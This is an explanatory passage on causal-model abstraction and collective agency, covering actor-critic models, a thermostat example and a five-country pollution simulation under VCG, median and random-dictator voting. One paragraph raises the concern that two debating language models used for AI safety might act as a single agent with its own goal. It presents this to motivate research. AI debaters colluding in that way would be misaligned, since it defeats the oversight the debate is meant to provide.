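*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* applies the requirement to *Discovering Agents*. In the actor-critic system, "the critic's estimates" conveniently summarize a huge number of calculations. An experimenter must edit particular weights in a network to change them, and every edit that produces the same estimates should have the same effects on the rest of the model. The post acknowledges that this only justifies one model by appeal to another, more detailed one. It suggests that in practice the chain ends with a model people already trust, such as physics or the program's code. One of Weichwald's co-authors replied that this unsolved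 problem is a main reason Pearl's framework probably won't be a good mathematical framework for agency. Another reader pointed out that any statement about what would happen "if X were the case" has the same problem, since X could come about in many ways.

Requiring consistent effects still leaves several acceptable frames. For example, the thermometer has the same effect on readings whether or not the model includes its blueprint. The choice between frames can then depend on what someone wants to know. A shop that wants to stock accurate thermometers can ignore blueprints, but a manufacturer needs to consider them to find out why a whole batch reads two degrees too high.

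### When one model simplifies another

People often treat groups as agents, as when they say a country wants something. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses the idea of consistent interventions to work out when this is justified. Kenton and colleagues had called the coarse actor-critic graph accurate, but the paper points out that they gave no argument for that claim.

In this framework, a variable is an agent for a given utility if its mechanism responds rationally to that utility whatever the other mechanisms are. Responding rationally usually means choosing a policy that maximises the utility's expected value. Every variable is then an agent for a constant utility, so an agent is called "non-trivial" only if its behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

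This excludes the rock in the pipe but not the river that cuts a deeper bed when engineers lower the lake. The river's behaviour changes, and any change is rational under a constant utility. Read literally, the definition therefore makes the river a non-trivial agent, although it fails the formal test by Kenton and colleagues.

To compare two models, the modeller says which detailed variables correspond to each coarse variable and how to translate their values. The modeller also translates changes to mechanisms. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

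P(τ(*V*) in the detailed model after change *y*) = P(*V*\* in the coarse model after change ω(*y*))

Here *V* and *V*\* are the detailed and coarse variables, τ translates values and ω translates changes. In words, making a change in the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same outcome as simplifying the change and then making it in the coarse model. The abstraction is *strong* if, in addition, every possible change to a coarse mechanism corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

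According to Proposition 17 in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, the coarse actor-critic model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and its single agent maximises reward. The proof covers a system with two actions and two states. The critic's best estimate for each action equals that action's expected reward, as with the 0.64 and 0.44 for the two posts. The actor chooses the action with the higher estimate, which is therefore the one with the higher expected reward, so the two models always predict the same action.

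The proof assumes that the critic always gives its best estimate. If the critic were still learning, or if someone tampered with it, the actor might choose the calm post even though the angry one would bring more clicks. The coarse model would then predict the wrong post.

Proposition 16 gives conditions under which a coarse model can't contain a non-trivial agent that the detailed model lacks. Suppose the coarse model is a strong abstraction, and consider one of its variables. That variable is not a non-trivial agent if

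1. the mechanisms of all the detailed variables that make it up are constant, so they never respond to other mechanisms, and
2. the translation of its direct causes loses no information.

A thermostat shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose it turns the heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees, but a coarse model records only whether the room is below 25. In January, 90 percent of the readings below 25 are also below 20, so the thermostat turns the heater on in 90 percent of the cases that the model records as "below 25". In May, it does so in only 40 percent. The thermostat has followed the same rule throughout, but its policy appears to have adapted to the weather because the model doesn't record whether the room is below 20.

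The paper suggests that results of this kind could one day help check AI safety methods in which two language models debate each other. These methods assume that the debaters are opponents, and they could fail if the pair acted as one agent with its own goal.

Two agents can share a goal without forming a single agent. Suppose two friends want to meet. Meeting at the station is worth 1 to both, meeting in the park is worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. If each expects the other at the station, neither gains by going to the park alone, so they may keep meeting at the station. A single agent that controlled both friends would always choose the park, so the friends don't form a collective agent by the standard of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They would form one if each chose assuming the other would adapt, since both would then go to the park. Algorithm 2 would merge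 them either way because they share a utility, as it merged the human and the robot.

### Countries as agents

An exact match between two models is a lot to ask of real groups, but one can also measure how well a coarse model predicts. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* does this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

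*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total for all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers change how much citizens gain from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, by lowering *a*. In the detailed model, the result is an equilibrium, in which no citizen could do better by acting differently. In the coarse model, each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form and its own *A*, *B* and *D*. Its best level of pollution is then

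*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

A neural network learns from 1,000 simulated changes to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers then test its predictions on 500 new changes, for three voting rules.

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make it best for them to be honest, and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum of their utilities. Under median voting, it chooses the middle one of the levels citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, it does what one randomly chosen citizen wants. For instance, if three citizens who care equally want levels of 2, 3 and 10, and we ignore the other countries, VCG voting gives the average, 5. Median voting gives 3, and a random dictator could give any of the three.

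The table compares the coarse model's average error with the error from predicting that pollution won't change at all.

| Voting rule | Countries as agents | Predicting no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The success with VCG voting follows mathematically, because the citizens' utilities add up to another utility of the same form, in which *A* is the sum of the citizens' *a*, and likewise for *B* and *D*. The country is therefore exactly an agent of the assumed kind, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The result for median voting is more informative, because a median voter country is not guaranteed to have one stable utility of this form.

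However, this comparison is only weak evidence that the countries are agents. A prediction of no change is easy to beat, and a network that learned to predict pollution directly from citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might do just as well. The Bayesian test is stricter because it compares the agent description with a device description.

The failure under the random dictator rule doesn't show that these countries lack agency either. After the random draw, each country's pollution maximizes its dictator's utility, given what the other countries do. The network predicts poorly because none of its variables indicates who will be drawn. If the researchers added a variable for the dictator's identity, the coarse model could predict each country's pollution from a single utility again.
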